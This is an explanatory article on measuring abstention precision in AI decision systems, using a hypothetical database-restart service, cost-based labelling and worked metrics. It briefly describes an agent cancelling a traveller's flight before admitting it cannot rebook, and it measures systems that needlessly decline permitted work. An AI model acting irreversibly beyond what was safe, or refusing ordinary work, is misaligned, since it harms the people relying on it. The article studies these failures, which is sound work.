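# Abstention precision: measuring whether an AI decision system declines the right cases

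## What it means for an AI system to abstain

An AI system that decides cases can usually decline to decide one, which researchers call abstention. For example, it may leave a question unanswered, or leave a faulty server alone and call an engineer. Abstention precision is the share of declined cases that the system was right to decline. The measure matters most where a wrong action does far more harm than a delay.

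A hypothetical service handles 1,000 incidents a month in a company's computer systems. One night a database slows down and customers' pages take half a minute to load. The service can restart the database by itself. If stuck connections are the cause, a restart clears them and the pages recover within a minute or two. If a disk is failing, the database may not come back up, which would take down every application that reads from it, including those still working despite the slowdown. The two causes look much alike in the measurements the service has.

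The service could restart the database. It could ask the on-call engineer whether anyone has seen disk errors on that machine. It could hand the incident over to the engineer, along with the evidence it has gathered, or it could do nothing.

Abstention is the system's choice not to answer or act on a case. For a service that decides whether to restart a slow database, asking a question or handing the case to an engineer counts as abstaining, provided the service doesn't restart the database in the meantime. Doing nothing also counts if the service chose to, but not if it crashed or never noticed that the database was slow. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for software agents built on language models, uses a stricter definition. Agents must explicitly refuse or ask for clarification by the end of the task, and they get no credit for silently halting halfway.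 The stricter definition has a practical advantage at night, because an engineer who doesn't know that the service has declined can't take over.

Liu and colleagues separate tools that only read or check from tools that change something, so a service can query logs for an hour and still abstain. A system that has already changed something has not abstained, even if it then says it cannot finish the task. In one of their examples, an agent cancels a traveller's flight, finds no suitable seat on the next one, and only then reports that it cannot complete the rebooking.

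In selective prediction, a system may decline some inputs and is judged on how many it accepts and how well it performs on those. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor combined with a rejector. The rejector can filter inputs before they reach the predictor, use the predictor's confidence to decide afterwards, or be built into the same model as the predictor. The paper gives two reasons to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has, as when a failing disk and stuck connections produce the same slow pages. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data, as when a company has moved to a new kind of database and the training data includes no failures of that kind.

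### From the reject option to agents

The idea has roots in machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 allowed a recognition system to reject an input instead of guessing. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) counts them among the earliest on the subject. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best possible rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates. Chow assumed that the designer knows the underlying probabilities in full, and weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for a rejection.

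*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates the simplest version of the reject option, which is still in use. The designer adds a "reject" label, which the classifier gives whenever the probability of its most likely ordinary label falls below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the classifier rejects more cases and normally makes fewer errors on those it accepts.

El-Yaniv and Wiener named the subject "selective classification" and gave it a firmer theory. Their selective classifier pairs a function that assigns a label with one that decides whether to output it. They describe the pair by its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and its risk, the average loss on the accepted inputs. Most earlier work had added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of coverage and risk any method could achieve.

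El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a noise-free setting, where one of the candidate rules classifies everything correctly. In this setting, a learner can guarantee that it makes no mistake on any input it accepts. It keeps every candidate rule that agrees with the training data and rejects any new input on which those rules disagree. The correct rule is among those it keeps, so when they all agree, they must be right. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of inputs the learner has to reject shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee can become worthless. Even for classifiers that draw a straight boundary between two classes, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution of inputs on which a learner that is allowed no errors must reject everything. Real incidents are noisy and no perfect rule is available, so for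 a service that restarts databases, the result is mainly a warning about how much coverage may be lost by requiring zero errors.

Abstention is harder to define for language models than for classifiers with an explicit "reject" output, because a model that writes free text can hedge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests built around unanswerable questions, counts any response that refrains from answering directly as an abstention. This includes "I don't know" as well as longer replies that answer part of the question and explain why the rest has no answer. In one example, a dog owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. More medical knowledge would not make this question answerable, so the model has to detect that the weight is missing.

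For agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks through software tools over several steps, the timing of the decision to abstain matters. Liu and colleagues point out that the reason to abstain may only emerge partway through a task, after the agent has opened a file or queried a register. By then the agent may already have done something it cannot undo, such as restarting a database, whereas a wrong answer to a question changes nothing by itself and the user can ignore it.

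### Refusal on grounds of policy

Language models also decline some requests because a rule requires it, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon. This can look just like abstention from outside, and researchers disagree about whether to count it as abstention. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) do count it in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models. In their framework, a model should abstain if the question has no answer, if the model lacks confidence in its response, or if the question or the response conflicts with human values. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish abstaining on questions with no definite answer, which they study, from refusing on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish refusing a malicious goal from abandoning a well-meant task that has turned out to be unsafe or impossible.

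When measuring abstention precision, it seems better to count policy refusals separately and judge them against the policy. Suppose a company forbids all restarts during the last two days of the financial quarter. An AI service that obeys is following a rule, which is no evidence that it can tell a failing disk from stuck connections. If the company counts those refusals as correct abstentions, abstention precision rises even though the service's judgement hasn't changed.

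The line between abstaining and refusing on policy is not always clear. Liu and colleagues include harm among the reasons for an agent to withhold an action, and many company rules were written in response to past harm. A workable test is to ask why the service declined. It abstained if it lacked the knowledge to choose, or if it could find no safe action given the facts of the incident. It refused on policy if a standing rule would have excluded the action whatever the facts.

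### Four outcomes

Evaluating a case means establishing whether the system acted and whether it should have. A should-decline case is one where the right choice, under a stated standard, is to abstain. A should-act case is one where the right choice is to act. The table shows the four combinations, using the slow database as the example. The standard here is deliberately crude and is based only on what a restart would have done.

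| | Should-decline case (the disk is failing) | Should-act case (connections are stuck) |
|---|---|---|
| **The system abstained** | Right abstention: the service calls an engineer, who replaces the disk | Needless abstention: an engineer gets out of bed to press restart |
| **The system acted** | Missed abstention: the restart takes the database down | Right decision to act: the restart clears the connections |

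An engineer could fairly object to this standard. If the service couldn't tell the two causes apart, calling for help may have been sensible even on the night the connections turned out to be stuck. A different standard would put that incident in the other category, so anyone who reports these outcomes also has to state the standard.

The bottom right cell also combines two outcomes. Deciding to act can be right even when the action is wrong, for instance if the service restarts the wrong machine. Wen and colleagues therefore use five cells instead of four, dividing answers to answerable questions into correct and incorrect ones.

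The cells give four measures. Abstention precision is the share of declined cases (top row) that the system should have declined. Abstention recall is the share of should-decline cases (left column) that the system did decline. The over-abstention rate is the share of should-act cases (right column) that the system declined. Coverage is the share of all cases on which the system acted or answered, rightly or not.

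None of these measures is much use alone. A service that abstains only once a month, when a disk has obviously failed, has perfect abstention precision, but it may also have restarted a dozen databases it should have left alone. Wen and colleagues recommend reporting measures of abstention alongside task performance and coverage because no single measure captures everything.

### What accuracy leaves out

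Accuracy on acted cases is the share of the system's actions or answers that were correct, so it excludes declined cases. If the incidents the service declined last month had all been stuck connections that a restart would have cleared, rather than failing disks, its abstention precision would have been zero instead of perfect. Its accuracy on acted cases would have been the same, because it acted on none of those incidents.

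A system can raise its accuracy by declining cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier trivially achieves zero risk by rejecting every input. Coverage would reveal this extreme case because it would also be zero. When a system declines only some cases, coverage helps less, because it shows how many cases the system declined but not whether they were the right ones.

Including declined cases in the score as errors penalizes the service equally for sparing a failing disk and for waking an engineer unnecessarily. Counting correct abstentions as successes is fairer, and Wen and colleagues list an overall accuracy of this kind, but it combines two skills in one number. A system that answers well but declines badly can get the same score as one that does the reverse.

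The older literature on classifiers had a separate measure for declined cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish prediction quality, which concerns the accepted inputs, from rejection quality, which compares the share of would-be mistakes among the rejected inputs with the share of mistakes in the whole data set. Rejection quality is closely similar to abstention precision, if a case counts as one the system should decline when the predictor would have been wrong. To calculate it, an evaluator makes the predictor answer the rejected inputs. This is harmless with stored test data, but with a live database it would mean carrying out the restart that the service declined.

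Accuracy is not a reliable substitute for a missing measure of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found no general rule that more accurate systems abstain better. The relation varied between data sets, and on questions about events after the models' training, higher accuracy was associated with worse abstention.

### Automated remediation and guard metrics

Automated remediation software, such as the invented service, diagnoses a fault in a running system and repairs it. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models used to run networks and computer services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) rank such software by autonomy. At the lowest level, an assistant can only read and summarise. At higher levels, the software suggests what to investigate, then drafts repairs for a person to approve, and at the highest level it applies changes continuously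 and checks the results. They find fairly strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but much thinner evidence for executing changes. Abstention also matters most when software executes changes, since a person can discard a bad draft. Bilal and colleagues want independent checks between the software's proposal and its execution. These checks complicate the counting a little, because a service that orders a restart has not abstained, even if a check blocks the restart.

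A guard metric is a measure that must not worsen beyond a set limit while a team improves a different metric. Suppose the company wants to raise abstention precision, and its engineers tune the service to decline only when the danger is obvious. Nearly every remaining abstention is right, so abstention precision rises. But the service now restarts databases it used to leave alone, and some of those restarts bring down healthy applications. Such harm to healthy parts of the system is collateral damage, and a limit on it, fixed before the tuning began, would give the company grounds to reject the change. The human override rate can serve as a second guard. It tracks how often people reverse, reject or replace the service's decisions, including abstentions, so a rise can alert the company that its engineers have stopped agreeing with the service even while abstention precision improves.

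## Deciding which cases the system should have declined

To calculate abstention precision, someone has to label each declined case as should-decline or should-act. Researchers use three standards, which can give the same case different labels. Under a case-based standard, a system should decline when no correct answer or safe action exists. Under a system-relative standard, it should decline when it would have made a mistake. Under a loss-based standard, it should decline when acting has a higher expected loss than declining.

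### Cases with no good answer

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) gives a simple example of the case-based standard. A classifier that sorts pictures of dogs into breeds has no correct label for a picture of a cat, so a person can label that picture "abstention".

Researchers can also create such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues took maths and science questions with known answers and deleted everything before the final question, which left too little information to answer it. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from Arctic research and replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so the only right choice left was "I abstain from answering".

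*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists three conditions that justify a pause by an agent: it lacks an input that the operation requires, it cannot confirm the state of the system it is working on, or it lacks approval for a high-impact step. An incident service told to restart "the orders database" lacks an input if there are two of them. If it has sent a restart command and received no reply, it cannot confirm whether the database is already restarting. Cases of missing approval belong with the policy refusals, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want policy to determine which steps need approval.

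Case-based labels don't depend on the system, so a company can label a set of incidents once, before any service has run on them, and use those labels to compare two services or two versions of the same service.

Few real incidents have no remedy, which makes it hard to decide which ones the service should have declined. A failing disk can be replaced, for example, but the service can't do that. Labellers therefore need a list of the actions the service can take. Even for questions, the boundary is not always clear. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a group of questions about counterfactual scenarios because speculating might have been a better response than abstaining.

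### Cases the system would have got wrong

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) applies the system-relative standard to models that answer questions about pictures. Under this standard, a model should abstain exactly when its answer would be wrong. To decide whether it should have declined a question, an evaluator needs an answer key and the answer the model would have given.

This standard directly captures the errors that abstention prevents. It also covers ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge, which a case-based standard leaves out. A model that can't reliably name the capital of Mongolia should abstain when asked for it, even though the question has an answer.

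The two standards can lead to different verdicts on a large share of a model's abstentions. In the test by Wilcox and colleagues, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that included the correct option, and the test counts all of these as false abstentions. Under a system-relative standard, an abstention would be right wherever the model would otherwise have chosen a wrong option. The test doesn't show how often that was the case, because it didn't make the model answer.

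Wilcox and colleagues also use both standards in one set of scores. Their abstention precision is case-based, because an abstention counts as right only if the correct option is missing. Their abstention recall also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions. They point out this difference, but a reader who saw only the two scores could easily miss it.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that the two standards call for different abilities. He tested five language models on questions they answered correctly, questions they answered wrongly, and questions with no answer. The models' confidence in their answers was fairly good at separating correct answers from the rest, but it barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. On real users' questions, some of which rested on a false premise, confidence scored only 0.50 to 0.58 at spotting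 the false premises, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Signals from the models' internal states scored 0.69 to 0.73 with the same kind of trained classifier. A system that is good at declining questions it would get wrong could therefore still be poor at declining questions nobody should answer.

The system-relative standard has two drawbacks for a service that repairs databases. Its labels become outdated when the service improves, because the new version may handle incidents that the old one would have got wrong. It also gives all errors equal weight, so wrongly restarting a test database counts the same as wrongly restarting one that processes customers' payments.

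### Weighing the costs

The cost-based standard takes the size of the harm into account. Its usual form is Chow's rule, named after the C. K. Chow of the early character-recognition papers. Suppose a correct action costs nothing, a wrong action costs *c*, and declining costs *d*. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong. Then:

- expected cost of acting = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pc*
- expected cost of declining = *d*

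Declining is cheaper when *pc* is greater than *d*. Dividing both sides by *c* gives the rule: decline when *p* is greater than *d*/*c*.

For the incident service, suppose a wrong restart is 20 times as bad as calling an engineer. The limit is then 1/20, or 5%. The service should restart the database if the chance of a wrong restart is below 5% and call the engineer if it is above. At exactly 5%, the two choices are equally good.

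The rule can also include a cost for correct predictions, as Hendrickx and colleagues do, though this cost is usually zero. If a successful restart costs 0.2 because it disconnects users for a minute, the limit becomes (1 − 0.2)/(20 − 0.2), or about 4%. The cost of declining can also vary from case to case, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If waking an engineer at three in the morning costs 2 instead of 1, the limit for that incident rises to 2/20, or 10%.

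Labellers don't need to know *p* exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the limit. If the limit is 5%, two engineers who put the chance of failure at 10% and 40% would give the case the same label.

They need a trustworthy source for *p*. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data and therefore inexact. Using the service's own confidence to label its cases would be worse. If an overconfident service misjudged a restart's risk as 3%, the restart would be labeled should-act on the basis of that mistake.

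The record of similar incidents is a better source, but it may be small. Suppose 8 of 100 earlier restarts in similar conditions failed. The best estimate of the risk is 8%, but if the true risk were exactly 5%, about one in eight samples of that size would contain at least 8 failures. A case this close to the 5% limit may deserve a "disputed" label.

### A restart that worked

Suppose a restart has a 92% chance of success, the service carries it out, and the database recovers. Under the case-based standard, the service should have acted, because a safe action existed. It should also have acted under the system-relative standard, because it made no mistake. Under the cost-based standard, it should have declined, because the 8% chance of failure exceeds the 5% limit. Acting had an expected cost of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, compared with 1 for declining.

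The cost-based label makes more sense over a hundred incidents of the same kind, although an engineer who had just watched the database recover might find it absurd. If the service restarts the database every time, about eight restarts fail, at a total cost of 160, whereas calling an engineer every time costs 100.

The labels can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a restart with a 97% chance of success fails, it is a should-decline case under the system-relative standard but a should-act case under the cost-based standard, because the expected cost of acting was only 0.6.

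For a service that repairs live systems, the cost-based standard seems best, because a wrong restart does much more harm than a phone call. The case-based standard is more convenient for tests that compare several systems. The system-relative standard works well for question answering, where an evaluator can safely make the system answer and check whether the answer is wrong.

### Hindsight

Part of the disagreement over the successful restart comes from hindsight. The labels under the case-based and system-relative standards relied on the restart's outcome, which nobody knew when the service had to decide. A labeller could instead apply the case-based standard to the evidence available at the time. If that evidence left a serious chance of a failing disk, the labeller might well conclude that no action was safe enough.

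Labelling by outcome is easy and leaves little room for dispute, but it rewards lucky actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe an example in AgentBench, a widely used set of tests for agents. In its database tasks, the scoring compares the final state of a table with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked it first.

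Labeling cases by outcome also gives different labels to cases that no system could have told apart. Of a hundred restarts with a 92% chance of success, about 92 would be labeled should-act and eight should-decline, even though the evidence was the same in all of them. Tuning a service on those labels would teach it to restart despite the 8% chance of failure.

The company can cut off each incident record at the moment of decision, so that the label depends only on what the service could have known. Kirichenko and colleagues did something similar with questions about recent events. They compared two versions of a question set, dated October and December 2024, and labelled a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed in between. The models had finished training before the December version, so they could not have known the new answer. A model that guessed it correctly would still have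 failed to abstain when it should have.

The labeller should count anything the service could easily have looked up as something it could have known. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that an agent which can't confirm something make one limited check before continuing or handing over. If a quick look at the disk's error log would have revealed the fault, the labeller should take the log into account even if the service never opened it. Otherwise, a reckless restart could look reasonable just because the service checked nothing.

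Outcomes are still useful under this approach because the failure rate of past restarts helps estimate the risk of the next one, even though the result of a single restart is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound.

### Labelling the cases

Before anyone labels a case, the company should write down the standard, including the available actions, the evidence that counts, and any costs it uses. A short trial is also worthwhile, because people can misread even a written brief. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three people marked the points where someone should have interrupted a software agent during a run of 56 actions. One flagged 53 of the 56, apparently thinking that the task was to describe each action. Modgil discarded those labels and had the person start again with a clearer brief.

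Labellers should not see what the system chose. If they know that the service called an engineer, they may look for reasons why that was right. For *DelegationBench*, a set of 156 scenarios about when an agent should check with its user, Pochampally (2026) hid the models' decisions and his own expectations from three labellers, who worked independently and in different random orders. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, the labellers also could not see an automatic judge's labels. With real incidents, cutting off the record at the moment of decision also helps hide the system's choice, since later entries would show whether the service had restarted the database.

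At least two people should label each case, and the company should report how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading when one label is rare. If two labellers each pick 5% of cases at random as should-decline cases, they will agree on about 90% of all cases. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

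Published figures vary widely, partly depending on what people had to judge. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) covers safety decisions about requests that include images, and *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) covers ambiguous search queries. For *AgentLens* (2026), labellers identified what a software agent was doing at each point, such as exploring files or checking an edit.

| Study | What the labellers decided | Labellers and cases | Agreement |
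|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens* | What the agent was doing | 7 (2 of them language models), 200 steps | Fleiss' kappa 0.933 |
| *A Small Model Asks Better* | Whether a query was ambiguous | 2, 80 queries | Cohen's kappa 0.875 |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Whether to allow, warn, review or refuse | 2, 27,819 cases | 85.51% (raw percentage) |
| Pochampally | Whether the agent should act | 3, 156 scenarios | Krippendorff's alpha 0.543 |
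| Pochampally | Whether to act, ask permission, request a fact or refuse | 3, 156 scenarios | Krippendorff's alpha 0.437 |
| Modgil | Which actions called for an interruption | 3, 56 actions | Krippendorff's alpha 0.047 |

People seem to agree well on what an agent is doing or whether a query is ambiguous, but much less on what an agent should do. This comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and labellers. Two of the study's own authors judged the ambiguous queries, and Modgil's figure comes from a single run. None of the five studies had on-call engineers label real incidents, so a company would have to measure agreement among its own engineers.

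Low agreement among labellers makes abstention precision less informative. Any two of Pochampally's labellers disagreed on 20% to 26% of the scenarios when making the simple choice of whether the agent should act. A difference of a few percentage points between two services could therefore easily depend on who did the labelling.

### Disputed cases

When three labellers choose between two labels, there is always a majority, so a case can look settled even though one of the three disagreed. Pochampally's three labellers chose among four responses. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70. On the remaining seven, each labeller chose a different response, and Pochampally left those scenarios unlabelled.

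Other researchers settle disputed cases or remove them. *Guarding with Judgment* sent 4,964 cases to another round of review, including 932 where the two people had agreed but a model's assessment differed. The reviewers for *AURA-Eval* gave unresolved cases a final label but kept it separate from the original labels, which preserved the record of disagreement. *AURA-Eval* also dropped eight samples from its test, some because the scenario was ambiguous and others because more than one label was defensible. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian replaced ambiguous pairs of scenarios.

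Removing disputed cases probably makes a test easier. All ten models in Pochampally's study agreed with the majority less often on split scenarios than on unanimous ones. The model with the highest agreement matched the majority on 83.5% of the unanimous scenarios and 62.0% of the split ones.

When reviewers disagree about whether the service should have declined a case, the company can't remove the case, because the incident has already happened. It should use a third label, "disputed", and report how many of the service's abstentions have that label. The reviewers' original labels are also worth keeping, because they show whether the dispute was over the facts, the risk or the wording of the standard.

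### Coding what the system did

Labellers decide what the system should have done. Someone also has to record what it did, which is not always obvious. Keeping the two tasks separate is safer, because a polite and well-argued handover could otherwise influence the labellers' judgement of whether the system should have handed the case over.

Partial answers are the hardest to classify. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies that decline to answer but offer a guess anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer with enough caveats as an abstention, but *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts a hedged guess such as "Most likely red" as an answer. A company can state in advance how it will count partial abstentions and record them separately from full abstentions and answers, as Kirichenko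 and colleagues did when they checked 300 responses by hand. The rule can be simpler for repairs. If the service restarts one database and refers another to an engineer, it has acted on the first and abstained on the second.

Clarifying questions count as abstentions while the service waits for a reply, but Pochampally recommends distinguishing requests for permission from requests for a missing fact. A service lacks authority if it asks whether it may restart a database, and lacks information if it asks which database to restart. Questions may also warrant a smaller penalty than handovers. If the penalty is a quarter as large and the reply settles the matter, the limit under Chow's rule falls from 5% to 1.25%, so the service should ask at much lower levels of risk.

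The coder needs the service's logs to classify a silent halt, because a deliberate pause and a silent error look the same from outside. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make this point and want a record of every pause that includes the action the agent withheld, the condition it could not meet and what happened next. A halt counts as an abstention only if the log shows that the service stopped deliberately. Otherwise, the coder might credit the service for an error.

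A handover is an abstention only if it comes before any attempted repair. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a good handover explains what the agent attempted, which condition it couldn't meet and what the person now has to decide. An alert without this information can still be a correct abstention, but the engineer will have to start the diagnosis from scratch.

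## Calculating abstention precision separately from accuracy

Suppose two versions of the incident service, System A and System B, handle the same 1,000 incidents. By the case-based standard, 100 are should-decline cases and 900 are should-act cases. System A declines 120 incidents and acts on 880. System B declines 300 and acts on 700.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right abstention | 80 | 90 |
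| Needless abstention | 40 | 210 |
| Missed abstention | 20 | 10 |
| Correct action on a should-act case | 818 | 651 |
| Wrong action on a should-act case | 42 | 39 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every action on a should-decline case was wrong, because no safe action existed. System A therefore took 62 wrong actions, 20 on incidents it should have declined and 42 on incidents where a safe repair existed but it chose a different one.

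### The formulas

Six measures follow from these counts:

- abstention precision = right abstentions ÷ all abstentions
- abstention recall = right abstentions ÷ all should-decline cases
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- over-abstention rate = needless abstentions ÷ all should-act cases
- coverage = cases acted on ÷ all cases
- accuracy on acted cases = correct actions ÷ cases acted on

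| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention precision | 80/120 = 66.7% | 90/300 = 30.0% |
| Abstention recall | 80/100 = 80.0% | 90/100 = 90.0% |
| F1 | 72.7% | 45.0% |
| Over-abstention rate | 40/900 = 4.4% | 210/900 = 23.3% |
| Coverage | 880/1,000 = 88.0% | 700/1,000 = 70.0% |
| Accuracy on acted cases | 818/880 = 93.0% | 651/700 = 93.0% |

The two systems have the same accuracy, but the on-call engineers could tell them apart. Over a 30-day month, System B calls them needlessly seven times a day, and System A a little more than once a day. But System B misses ten fewer cases it should have declined. Whether that is worth 170 extra calls depends on how much damage a bad repair does, which none of the six measures includes.

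F1 combines precision and recall in one number that lies closer to the lower of the two. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training language models to abstain, uses it as the main measure of abstention. F1 equals 2 × right abstentions ÷ (2 × right abstentions + needless abstentions + missed abstentions), so it weights needless and missed abstentions equally. That weighting is wrong for a company that considers a wrong restart 20 times as bad as a phone call, so the company shouldn't choose between A and B on F1 alone.

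### Why recall must stand beside precision

Missed abstentions don't appear in the formula for precision. If System A declined only one incident, an obviously failed disk, its precision would be 1/1, or 100%. Its recall would be 1/100, or 1%, and its F1 about 2%.

A service that declines everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, the share of cases it should decline. A service that declines at random would also average 10% precision. System B's 30% looks less bad against that baseline, since it is three times as high, and System A's 66.7% is nearly seven times as high.

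System B declined 300 incidents when only 100 should have been declined, so its precision couldn't have exceeded 33.3% however well it chose them. These counts don't show whether System B is worse than System A at choosing which incidents to decline or is just set to decline more often.

If a service declines nothing all month, its abstention precision is 0/0, which is undefined. The company should report "no abstentions" rather than 0% or 100%.

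Kirichenko and colleagues calculated precision to account for over-abstention, but focused on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision. A company whose engineers get needless calls at night can't assume that its own service has high precision.

### Scoring System A by its own mistakes

Under the system-relative standard, a case is labelled should-decline if the system would have got it wrong. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), a paper on finding gaps in language models' knowledge, applies the same precision and recall formulas to these labels.

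All 62 of System A's wrong actions now count as missed abstentions, including the 42 where a safe repair existed. The 80 right abstentions are still right, because any action would have failed. The other 40 abstentions are harder to score, because nobody knows what would have happened if the service had acted. If they had failed at the same rate as the should-act cases where the service did act (42 of 860, or 4.9%), about two of them would have failed.

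| | Case-based | System-relative |
|---|---|---|
| Right abstentions | 80 | 82 |
| Needless abstentions | 40 | 38 |
| Missed abstentions | 20 | 62 |
| Abstention precision | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Abstention recall | 80.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy on acted cases | 93.0% | 93.0% |

Recall falls by 23 percentage points although the service did nothing differently. A gap between one service's case-based recall and another's system-relative recall could therefore come from the different standards as well as from differences between the services.

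The assumption about the 40 needless abstentions affects precision more than recall. The service presumably declined those incidents because they looked risky, so more than two might have failed. If ten had failed, precision would be 75.0% and recall 59.2%. If all 40 had failed, precision would be 100% and recall 65.9%.

Knowing how often the service would have been right also helps interpret its accuracy. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper limit. If a system would be right on a share *p* of all cases and acts on a share *c*, its accuracy on acted cases can't exceed *p*/*c*, or 100% if *p*/*c* is larger. The limit holds because choosing which cases to accept can't increase the number the system would get right. The paper applies it to rare diseases, where small language models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of the rarest cases. Even if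 a model chose perfectly which tenth of those cases to accept, its accuracy on them would be at most 46%.

System A would have been right on 856 of the 1,000 incidents (818 it acted on and 38 it declined), so its accuracy at 88.0% coverage could not have exceeded 97.3%. System B took 49 wrong actions even though it declined 300 incidents. It could have avoided every failure by declining a different 300, unless more than 161 of its 210 needless abstentions would also have failed. The same 93.0% accuracy is therefore probably a weaker result for System B.

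### The share of should-decline cases

Abstention precision also depends on how common should-decline cases are. Let *r* be the recall, *o* the over-abstention rate and *s* the share of should-decline cases. Right abstentions then make up *rs* of all cases and needless abstentions make up *o*(1 − *s*), which gives:

- abstention precision = *rs* ÷ (*rs* + *o*(1 − *s*))

Take a service much like System A, with a recall of 80% and an over-abstention rate of 5%, and change only the mix of incidents:

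| Share of should-decline cases | Right abstentions per 1,000 | Needless abstentions per 1,000 | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The service distinguishes the two kinds of incident equally well in all three rows. When should-decline cases are rare, it has fewer of them to decline correctly and more should-act cases to decline by mistake.

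Tests of abstention often resemble the top row. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) introduced Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test in which exactly half the questions have no correct option. The paired questions of Wilcox and colleagues are also split evenly. An even split makes it easier to compare how a model treats answerable and unanswerable questions, but precision on such a test is a poor guide to precision in a live service, where perhaps one incident in 50 is a should-decline case. To keep 94% precision, that service could needlessly decline only one of every 980 should-act cases.

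The calculation assumes that recall and over-abstention stay the same when the mix of incidents changes, but they may not. Engineers who write test cases tend to choose clear examples of failing disks, and those in live systems may be harder to recognise. Even so, if a company reports all three inputs, readers can estimate the precision for a different mix.

### Rejection quality

The effect of the mix is easier to see in odds. Among all incidents, the odds of a should-decline case are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. System A made 80 right abstentions and 40 needless ones, so among its abstentions the odds are 2 to 1, which is 18 times as high. Among System B's abstentions, the odds are only 3.9 times as high.

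Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, proposed this ratio, with system-relative labels, as their measure of rejection quality. For System A, rescored on its own mistakes, it is:

- rejection quality = (82 ÷ 38) ÷ (144 ÷ 856) = 12.8

Dividing recall by the over-abstention rate (56.9% ÷ 4.4%) gives the same number, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. If those two rates stay the same, rejection quality doesn't change with the share of should-decline cases. The service in the previous table, for example, has a rejection quality of 16 in every row. Rejection quality is therefore better than precision for comparing services that face different mixes of incidents. Precision is more useful to the engineer who answers the phone and wants to know how likely the call is to be necessary.

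Rejection quality has the same weakness as precision. If a service declines only cases it would have got wrong, its rejection quality is infinite, no matter how many other such cases it failed to decline. The service that declined one failing disk would have infinite rejection quality but a recall of 1%.

Condessa and colleagues pair it with two other measures: accuracy on the cases the system accepts, and "classification quality", the share of all cases where the system either acted correctly or rejected a case it would have got wrong. They prove that accuracy, classification quality and the share of rejected cases together determine all four counts. For System A, coverage and accuracy give 818 correct actions and 62 wrong ones, but don't show how many of the 120 abstentions were right. Its classification quality of 90.0% means that 900 of its 1,000 decisions were right. Subtracting the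 818 correct actions leaves 82 right abstentions, so the other 38 were needless. A reader therefore needs one more number besides coverage and accuracy to calculate abstention precision.

### Intervals for precision

System A's precision of 66.7% rests on only 120 abstentions, and another month would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, shows roughly how different. With *p* for the observed proportion, *n* for the number of abstentions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

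- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 80 of 120, the centre is 66.1% and the half-width is 8.3 points, so the interval runs from 57.8% to 74.5%. For System B's 90 of 300, it runs from 25.1% to 35.4%. The gap between the two systems is far too large to be due to chance variation in one month's incidents.

The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives almost the same range for System A. It is unreliable when there are few abstentions or nearly all are right. If a system abstains once and is right, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 21% to 100%.

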